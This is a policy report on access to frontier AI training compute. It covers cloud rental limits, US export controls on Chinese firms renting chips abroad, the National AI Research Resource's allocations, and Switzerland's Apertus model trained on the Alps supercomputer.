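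Sceptics reply that large buyers reserve capacity long before it reaches the open market. According to Jassy, buyers had reserved most of AWS's large blocks of capacity for 2027 by October 2026, and a good part of those for 2028. Long commitments make it easier for providers to recover the cost of the chips, so selling this way isn't necessarily unfair to newcomers.

The evidence suggests that competition works well for customers who need up to a few hundred chips and poorly for those who need thousands on one network. More small providers would make small clusters cheaper to rent but add little to the supply of large ones. Even if prices for small clusters collapsed, a newcomer might still have nowhere to complete the reference run.

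Better training methods might help newcomers more than lower prices would. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already took less computing than the reference run. If the computing needed for a frontier model falls to a third of the reference run, it will fit within AWS's limit for customers who book online. Experiments would still cost more than the final training run. Thomson's final run cost about 1% of the project's $40 million budget, most of which went on research, engineering and experiments that the team can reuse.

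## US rules on who may rent advanced chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for data centres abroad to supply large amounts of computing on advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China. Until then, those companies could legally rent chips that US law stopped them from buying.

### Why rental escaped export controls

Export controls apply when an item leaves the country or, once abroad, goes to a new user or is put to a new use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for which buyers. When a laboratory in Beijing rents a server in Malaysia, the server doesn't move or change owners. In 2009, before anyone was training frontier models on rented chips, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. It repeated this advice in 2014, when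 that was still the case, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

In May 2026 BIS reminded sellers that since 2023 they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country (Tolomia, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy a server with these chips without a licence, but it could rent an identical one from another company in Malaysia.

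For training, renting chips is nearly as good as buying them. At two bytes per parameter, a trained model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive, so the customer can download it and keep it after the rental ends. Renting does give the US government more leverage than selling, because officials can press a data centre to cut off a customer but can't recall chips that are already in China.

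### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. In November the newspaper reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. Those chips equal about 5,800 H100e, a fifth of what the reference run needs.

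China's largest developers seem to have done the same on a bigger scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance had probably trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It found much less information about Chinese customers renting inside the United States, which it explains by saying that they prefer other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

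The trade appears to be large. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Assuming a price of $2 per H100e-hour and five-year contracts, that sum would rent about 140,000 H100e, enough for nearly five reference runs at once. Some of that business may not have involved Chinese customers, because the same rule also restricted chip exports to five countries.

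### From customer checks to a licence

| Measure | What it meant for rental | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule, proposed January 2024 | US clouds would identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | BIS never made it final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide limits on chip exports, with conditions for large clouds | BIS dropped it in May 2025 and formally repealed it in November 2026 |
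| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would gain the power to license remote access itself | Passed the House in January 2026; still in Congress in late July |
| Cloud Security Act | Clouds could voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Overseas data centres need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

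The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and real owner, and to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identification requirement came from an order that Donald Trump signed in 2021, aimed at hackers who rented American servers under false names. The reporting requirement came from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the size of the reference run. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. Even with both requirements, the government would mainly have learned who was renting. A Chinese developer that gave its real name could have kept renting unless BIS took further action against it.

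The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), tried to control which countries the chips went to. Close US allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing. Most other countries each had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s until 2027, though approved cloud companies could build beyond it if they met security conditions. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis expected that the rule might seriously restrict Chinese companies' access to the cloud, depending on which providers won approval, but it also found a large loophole.

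BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said the rule burdened industry, "stifled American innovation" and offended countries in its second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*.

In January 2026, BIS made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The terms also covered rental. A buyer had to screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the seller had to list any remote users with ties to China or seven other places. That same month, the House of Representatives voted to restrict renting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the two developments "mixed signals".

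The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access, as it already can for exports, but would not itself ban any rental. BIS could act only where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

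Supporters pressed the Senate to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) argued that BIS could not fully enforce its controls without the bill. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also supports giving BIS the power but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

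### How the November rule works

BIS restricted rental without the new law. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts to serve such a customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its own licence.

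The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working in 16-bit format:

**990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips**

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or a little over 300 Blackwell chips. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete the reference run. The 368 B200s that Thomson Reuters used to adapt an existing model would be slightly over the limit. So without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or serve a moderate number of users, but not nearly enough to train a frontier model from scratch.

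BIS will decide on licences case by case, so this is not a complete ban. The rule exempts recommender systems for shops and social media. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus threatening to restrict their supply of new chips rather than to fine them, perhaps because it is less sure of its power over chips it allowed to be exported years ago. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

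The rule regulates only chips that people export or transfer abroad, so it seems to leave a Chinese company free to rent a large cluster inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over that kind of rental. Some officials may not mind the gap much, since US agencies can monitor a customer renting chips in Virginia more easily than one renting them in Johor.

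The rule also requires a licence for any export of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia by filing these reports, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers.

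### Clouds as intermediaries for regulators

The November rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, but not to report large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud providers. It compares them to banks, which identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments to the authorities, who decide what to do. A cloud provider would verify its largest customers, record how much computing they use and report any run above a set size. If a customer broke the law, the government could order the provider to cut off its access.

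The approach is attractive because there are few providers to supervise: only the five hyperscalers and some neoclouds could supply a cluster big enough for the reference run. The closest bill in Congress is the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, and a provider has little reason to report a customer who pays it hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

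Without opening a customer's files, a provider knows who pays, which chips the customer has, where they are and how long it has had them. From this, the provider can calculate the largest run the customer could have completed. An H100 at full speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours, and a customer who has used fewer can't have reached the threshold. At $2 an hour, 28 million hours cost $56 million, so very few customers would come near it.

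Above that minimum, the provider has to estimate utilisation. A customer with 29,000 H100s for 100 days could have trained a model with between 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, at 15% utilisation, and 10^26 FLOP, at 40%. Electricity use narrows the range, because chips draw less power when they are waiting. Sharp swings in power demand, like those at Colossus, also suggest a large training run. Chips that serve users send most of their output outside the cluster.

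These signs can't show what a model is learning or whether it is dangerous. Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise, because it mostly consists of a model generating text, much as it does for users. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses capable models trained with less computing, including most of the Claude models of 2026.

### When the developer owns the cluster

A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to report on it. When SpaceX trains Grok on Colossus 2, only SpaceX has the usage records. Similarly, Google both trains Gemini and is the company that would report the training run.

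Outsiders can still see the buildings and estimate their capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, the 1.0 gigawatt at SpaceX's two Memphis sites is enough for roughly 690,000 H100s. But outsiders can't tell from a site's capacity whether its chips are being used for one enormous training run, hundreds of experiments or users' requests.

Some arrangements fall between owning and renting. Under Anthropic Direct, for example, the partner that runs the building can see how much electricity it uses but may know much less about the computing jobs than Amazon or Google would as a cloud provider. If more developers lease data centres this way, regulators will learn less from cloud providers.

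Several laws apply to developers whether they rent or own their computing. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model for the European market passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the reference run. All three laws rely mainly on developers' own disclosures. A regulator could check a renter's reported computing use against its cloud provider's records, but checking an owner's would require an inspection or access to internal logs.

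The US government once planned to collect such information from owners too. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report very large training runs and clusters, and in September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports. The proposed threshold for a cluster was 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s, which Colossus would soon have passed. Trump revoked the order, which removed the basis for the plan.

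### Objections and replies

Privacy is a stronger objection to some of these measures than to others. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers collect identity details from every foreign customer, even a student renting one server for an afternoon. A scheme that covers only runs of 28 million chip-hours or more would exempt nearly everyone, and providers already have the billing records it needs. The few developers it covered would still have reason to worry, because the time and size of a training run are valuable secrets and a government database of them would attract spies. Disclosure to cloud providers is a smaller concern because they already have some of this information. Google, for example, knows how many chips Anthropic orders.

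A related worry is that customers will move to clouds outside US control. This was a serious weakness of the 2024 proposal, which applied only to American providers and their resellers. The November rule applies to the chips regardless of who owns them, so a Malaysian or Emirati owner of Nvidia servers has the same duty as Amazon does abroad. Customers can avoid the rule by using Chinese or smuggled chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and serve users from overseas, and its data indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, that would be about a million H100s, roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI thought all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. If even half that amount has reached China, closing the rental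 route will slow Chinese developers less than its supporters hope. It could also leave the US knowing less about what those developers train.

Customers could also split their work between providers so that none of them sees a large run. The BIS rule partly addresses this by counting data centres that share work over a network as one, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings. A customer using several unconnected providers is harder to catch, because each provider knows only its own share. The customer would need nearly 40 data centres to assemble 29,000 H100s in pieces below the threshold.

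The limit is fairly hard to evade when pretraining a frontier model, because the links between sites are slow, but it is easy to evade for experiments, generating synthetic data and much of reinforcement learning. Regulators could make evasion harder by combining reports from all providers, but only if the customer used the same name with each provider or the providers traced its real owners.

Small providers complain that such rules favour the largest clouds, which have lawyers and compliance staff. SemiAnalysis thought the Diffusion Rule gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign providers and neoclouds in second-tier countries. But the November threshold spares the smallest firms, because a provider with fewer than 760 H100s, worth about $27 million at Colossus prices, can't exceed it whoever its customers are.

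Medium-sized providers outside the US are in a harder position because they have enough chips to exceed the limit and could lose their future supply if just one customer has a hidden Chinese parent company. A cautious provider may turn away customers whose ownership it can't easily trace, including some start-ups with no connection to China.

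## The US National AI Research Resource: many small allocations

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program, gives researchers free time on advanced chips. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. NAIRR divides a modest pool of computing into many small allocations. Its main public machines together would need nearly five years to complete the reference run.

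### The plan and the money

The idea comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to form a task force and find out whether a shared national resource was feasible. The task force had 12 expert members, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

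The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed that a small independent organisation run the website and handle applications, while universities, national laboratories and companies ran the machines. The Task Force wanted enough ordinary clusters to serve many users, and at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

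The plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for computers, data and training in three rounds of $750 million, with new machines arriving every two years. At the Colossus price of $35,000 per chip, one round spent entirely on chips would have bought about 21,000, which could finish the reference run in about 135 days as a single cluster. The budget was therefore large enough to buy a public machine that could train a frontier model, though the Task Force never proposed spending a round that way.

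The money that followed was much smaller.

| Purpose | Task Force's plan | Money provided |
|---|---|---|
| Running the programme | $55–65 million a year | $7 million a year from September 2026 |
| Computers, data and training | $375 million a year on average | $30 million from NSF by mid-2025, plus donations worth about $80 million a year |
| Regional hubs | None | About $100 million in total |

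The $30 million figure comes from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. It probably leaves out the cost of most of the machines, which NSF had already bought for other research. The plan was also ambitious by NSF's standards. Its $375 million a year for resources is about 50% more than NSF's whole research computing office spent in the 2025 fiscal year, which was $249 million (NSF, 2026).

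The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF kept it going, and in September it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a lasting operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026), the centre will run a single national website, coordinate the organisations that provide machines, and train and support users. The award pays for this coordination rather than a new cluster.

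The regional hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026, will add some hardware. NSF expects to make about ten awards in each round, with no more than one per state or region. If ten hubs split the $100 million equally and spent all of it on chips at Colossus prices, each would get fewer than 300 chips.

### Applying for time

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but for most machines they needn't be US citizens. Universities, non-profits and government bodies qualify, as do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The project must involve AI, and the researchers must make their results openly available. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of allocation.

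| Allocation | Purpose | Time to use it | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Testing one machine before a larger request | Up to 3 months | Up to 2 weeks |
| Research | Most research projects | Up to 12 months | Up to 3 months |
| Classroom | University courses and short training | Up to 12 months | Similar to research |
| Deep Partnership | Joint work with a company or other partner | Varies | Varies |

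A research application is at most three pages long. Applicants explain what they want to do, calculate how many chip-hours it will take and show that their team can start at once. At least two reviewers assess each application. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce a project's chip-hours or move it to a different machine. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

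The wait for a decision seems to have grown. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* told applicants to expect one by the end of the month after they applied. Rising demand is a likely reason.

Requests have no fixed upper limit, but reviewers look for teams that have already worked at a similar scale, so a group that has only used four chips will struggle to justify asking for 400. It can use a start-up allocation to gather evidence, though a three-month trial on one machine is much smaller than a large training run.

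NAIRR also doesn't pay salaries, so researchers need another grant to pay the people who will use the chips. GovExec reports that NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some on AI. A team that loses its grant may have nobody left to use its allocation.

### The size of the pool

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated the pilot's computing capacity in 2024. It looked up the processors in six government-funded systems, converted their peak speeds to 16-bit format where it could, and added them up. The total was 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

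CSET described this as roughly 5,000 H100s. That implies a peak of about 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which matches a slower version of the H100. At the peak speed assumed for the reference run, the pool equals about 3,800 H100e. At 40% utilisation, the reference run would take 19 months if the pool is counted as 5,000 H100e and 25 months if it is counted as 3,800.

Even 25 months is unrealistic, because it would require six separate systems to work as one cluster and do nothing else. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, supplied 87.5% of the total and was due to close that October. Many of the machines were also nearly full with other scientific work.

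CSET therefore made a second estimate, of the computing that AI projects had actually received. It multiplied each project's hours on a machine by that machine's speed and got a total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the total for all projects falls to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over 1% of the reference run. The true amount was somewhat higher, because CSET left out 750,000 hours that projects had not yet assigned to a particular machine.

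In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed five public systems in the pool, with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. About 900 older A100s, each with less than a third of an H100's peak speed, add the equivalent of another 280. The main public chips now total about 1,650 H100e. This is less than in 2024 because Summit is no longer on the list, but more than three times what the pilot had then without Summit.

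These chips are still in different places. The largest H100-class system, Vista in Texas, has 608 of them and would take 13 years to complete the reference run alone. The Texas centre is also responsible for a bigger project, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which NSF pays for from a separate construction budget. Its director expects the facility to serve NAIRR users who need to work at scale, according to Bruch.

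### What companies give

Government agencies provide the supercomputers and many of the datasets, while companies and non-profits provide cloud time, software and access to their models. NVIDIA made one of the largest pledges, $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, according to NSF. FedTech (2024) reports that this buys about 1,000 node-months, equivalent to using 1,000 servers for one month. With the usual eight chips per server, that is 5.8 million chip-hours at about $4.10 each. Microsoft offered $20 million of credits for its cloud. Since CSET made its estimate, the cloud company Voltage Park has added one million H100-hours, according to an NSF announcement.

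AI developers mainly offer access to finished models. OpenAI promised up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to Claude. These gifts let researchers ask a model questions and study its answers, but not train such a model or examine its internal workings.

Donors set the dollar value of their own gifts, so gifts valued at $80 million a year are probably less useful to NSF than $80 million in cash, which it could use to buy whatever researchers needed most from the cheapest supplier.

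Donations are also less dependable than public machines. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues marked the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause", so new applicants could no longer count on them. Those of Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still open. Dahan and colleagues don't give a reason for the pauses, but researchers may have used up what the first three companies had promised.

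### One team's share

NAIRR served an average of about 360 teams and educators a year. If these users had the public machines to themselves and split the time equally, each would get about 40,000 H100-hours a year, equivalent to fewer than five H100s running continuously. The real average from public machines must be lower, because other scientists use them too.

Some allocations are much smaller. In an example that Dahan and colleagues give to teachers, a class of 150 students needs 3,000 GPU-hours for final projects, with each student using half an A100 for ten hours a week over two weeks. This is equivalent to about 470 H100-hours.

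| Amount of computing | H100-hours | Number needed to equal the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's gift, if every chip was an H100 | 5.8 million | 12 |
| Voltage Park's gift | 1 million | 69 |
| Generous average for one team | 40,000 | 1,700 |
| Training a language model with 6.9 billion parameters | 6,100 | 11,000 |
| Final projects for a class of 150 | 470 | 150,000 |

The language model in the table is from Pythia, a family of open research models. It is the largest Pythia model tested in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that eight H100s could train it in 32 days. A team with 40,000 H100-hours could train it six times, changing the data or method each time to compare the results, but couldn't train anything close to a frontier model.

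### What academics have without it

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most could use one to eight chips for a few days at a time, and only 10% had access to H100s. About 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several servers. Some complained of waiting two or three days for chips, and longer before conference deadlines.

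Very few rented from the cloud, and 85% had no budget for it. Renting would often have been poor value anyway, because an eight-chip A100 server cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from AWS for five years.

The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth, so academics frustrated by a lack of chips may have been more likely to answer. But an earlier survey of language researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), had similar results. Of the 229 people who answered its question about chips, some of them in industry, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to about 86% of all the chips in the survey.

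A researcher who can use four chips for five days would get more than eight times as many chip-hours, usually on faster chips, from even a tenth of the generous average in the table.

But universities don't always use the chips they already have. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a network of more than 1,400 GPUs at many institutions, led by the same university that hosts the new operations centre. These GPUs were only 21% busy on average, rising to 31% after the network let users reserve its A100s. So part of the shortage comes from chips being old, hard to reach or reserved for someone else.

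In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) suggests that universities lend spare time on their chips to outside teams through the operations centre. A university could still put its own researchers first, and would get something in return for its electricity and staff costs, such as computing time or access to the resulting model. This would suit experiments that fit on a few chips but do little for large training runs, because the spare chips are scattered and of many different types.

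### What researchers have done with their time

The number of projects has grown quickly. NAIRR had made about 340 awards by mid-2025, and NSF counted more than 800 research projects in September 2026. At least 6,000 students had used NAIRR by its second anniversary, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

Researchers at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used 134 million pairs of images and descriptions to train a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases. A team in San Diego is developing a model that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Cornell researchers used a start-up allocation to test how well AI systems tie and untie knots in a simulation. The systems did well on simple knots but worse on complicated ones.

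Other projects study the safety of AI. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into output that still looked normal. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, uses a public cluster in Illinois to let researchers examine what happens inside large language models.

NSF chose these examples to promote its own programme, so they show NAIRR's best results rather than its average ones. Many of the teams might have done the work without NAIRR, but later or on a smaller scale. The Task Force wanted to pay an outside evaluator $5 million a year to measure such results.

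### Many small projects or one large one

Supporters of small allocations argue that academics can do valuable work that companies neglect. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential model that OpenAI built in 2021 to connect images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to a particular training method, and it took three years for more careful experiments to show that they had given the method too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think the field would learn such things sooner if more small groups could afford to train models.

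Independent safety research is another reason to spread access widely. A company has little incentive to publish a serious weakness in its own product, and outsiders need computing power to look for one. The Task Force named auditing, testing and safety among the areas where wider access would help. Students also need practice on clusters before they can do any of this work, and a few hundred H100-hours is enough for a class.

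Critics reply that some questions need a large model. A weakness in a model with seven billion parameters may not exist in one with a trillion, and vice versa. Researchers can partly get around this by studying open-weight models, but they can't repeat the original training with different data to find out what caused a problem. CSET concluded in 2024 that the pilot was a significant first step, but that its computing power was still a fraction of what industry used. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that an NSF workshop also wanted pilot projects for work that needs more scale immediately.

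Merging the existing allocations wouldn't solve this problem. If NSF gave one team all 1,360 H100-class chips for 100 days, and the team could use them as a single cluster, it would complete less than 5% of the reference run. About 100 other teams would normally receive allocations in that time. With so little computing, supporting many small projects is the better choice. A government that wants its researchers to train larger models has to build a much bigger machine, as Switzerland has done, and the Task Force's budget would have allowed for one.

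Another criticism is that donors influence which research gets done. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the subjects their gifts would support. Companies also have seats on the committee that matches projects to resources, so they can see proposals from researchers who may want to criticise them. They have even more say in the Deep Partnerships. IBM and its partners set the deadlines for one of these and invited proposals on core AI or AI for science, according to Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025).

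Those two subjects cover nearly everything an AI researcher might propose, which suggests that this donor was not trying hard to direct the research. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can also have their proposals hidden from companies. This protects critics' plans but limits them to those machines. Researchers who want to test a company's closed model need that company to give them access in any case, and free credits are usually worth having even with conditions.

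## Switzerland's Alps: training a language model on a state-owned supercomputer

In 2025 Switzerland let one project use up to 4,096 chips of its national supercomputer, Alps, for several months. The project produced Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger model took about 7% as much computing as the reference run, but roughly five times as much as all the AI projects in the US pilot combined had received by CSET's 2024 count.

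Alps is at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which is part of ETH Zurich, a federal university. Its main section has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. ETH Zurich, CSCS and EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne, jointly led the Apertus project.

### The size of the run

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and around 6 million chip-hours. It learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. These figures give the average speed of each chip:

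**6.74 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (6 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second**

That is a utilisation of about 32%, somewhat below the reference run's 40%. This figure overstates actual utilisation, because the 6 million chip-hours leave out failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model after each restart. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a repeat of the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers utilisation to 21%.

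Six million chip-hours would cost $12 million at a long-contract price of $2 per chip-hour. The run used about a third as much compute as GPT-4's and less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra's. It stayed below the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Switzerland could have used more compute for training. At the same 32% utilization, all 10,752 chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than was used to train GPT-4. The reference run would occupy all of Alps for 11 months.

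### Technical problems

CSCS built Alps for many kinds of science, and nobody had trained a language model of this size on it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems engineers had to fix, most of which came from the software between the model and the hardware.

Storage was the first big problem. The chips read their training text from disks that other scientists were also using, so an unrelated job could slow the whole run. The engineers moved the text to faster flash storage. A subtler fault was in the network software, which sent certain small control messages in the same class as bulk data, so they got stuck whenever traffic was heavy. A bug in the Linux kernel also kept crashing servers during long jobs. Developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel version that CSCS had approved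 for Alps still lacked it.

Faults that hardly matter on a few servers can stop a large job. In later reinforcement learning work on Alps, programs on the same server picked their communication ports at random and sometimes chose the same one. This happened about 0.6% of the time on a small job, but on 256 servers the chance of at least one clash was 78%.

The learning itself went smoothly except when the team tried training the smaller model in an 8-bit number format. This was 26% faster, but after 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy and continued in 16-bit.

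A company would face many of these problems too, but could reuse the fixes immediately on its next run. CSCS has tried to do the same by turning its repairs into standard services, such as a check of every server before a job begins. This helped only partly with the next Apertus model, in 2026. The engineers recognised two network problems from the first run and solved them faster, but still spent the first weeks getting the software to work at full scale.

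### Sharing the machine

CSCS uses software to divide Alps into what look like separate clusters, one for each group of users. Staff can move servers between groups by changing the servers' labels. During the Apertus run, the AI group had about 1,500 of the 2,688 GH200 servers, and the rest served fields such as climate and weather research.

CSCS changed how it divided the machine as priorities changed. Coles and colleagues report that it temporarily gave Apertus more chips so that the project could meet its release deadline. When other urgent work took most of the machine, CSCS reserved enough servers for Apertus to make some progress. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks in 2026, and that the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends. The longest stage of that year's 70-billion-parameter run took 65 separate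 jobs. The interruptions did no lasting damage because the team regularly saved the model's state, but a company racing to release a product would find them very hard to accept.

Coles and colleagues don't say who ranked Apertus against other scientific projects. CSCS granted the computing time and also helped to lead the project, so the machine's owner was partly judging its own application. In the US programme, outside reviewers assess many small requests. The Swiss arrangement probably made it easier to set aside thousands of chips for one model, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the model was the best use of them. The same 6 million chip-hours could have given 150 research teams 40,000 each.

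The project also affected other users in less obvious ways. Preparing the training text slowed the shared storage for everyone. When the team checked which websites allowed AI training, it sent so many requests that internet providers suspected an attack. During work on the 2026 model, providers blocked an internet address that the whole centre shared.

### How good the first models were

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other open models but not with closed ones such as OpenAI's. They distinguish open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Ai2, is fully open.

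The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. "Base" means the model after pretraining, and "final" means after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | General knowledge, base | Swiss knowledge, base | General knowledge, final | School maths, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 60.2 | 69.6 | 77.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9 | 62.4 | 77.9 | 88.2 |
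| Llama 3.1 70B (base), 3.3 70B (final) | 75.9 | 68.6 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 88.6 |

Apertus did best in languages that other developers neglect. The larger base model beat every other model in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common-sense reasoning. But even on the team's own questions about Switzerland, both Apertus models scored lower than the large American and Chinese models.

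### Why more computing didn't help much

A shortage of chips doesn't explain these results very well. The larger Apertus model took about nine times as much computing as the smaller one, because it has nearly nine times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. Yet it scored less than four points higher on general knowledge before post-training, and two points lower on Swiss knowledge. OLMo 2 beat it with fewer than half the parameters. OLMo 2 very probably used less computing too, since it would have had to train on more than 30 trillion tokens to use as much as the larger Apertus model.

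The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, was too low. Developers normally find a good value by training many small models first, but the Apertus schedule left too little time for this. A budget for experiments might therefore have improved the model more than a longer final run.

The team's research had already saved a lot of computing elsewhere. In a trial with 3 billion parameters, a model with the team's changes to the design and training method matched a standard one after training on 30–40% less text.

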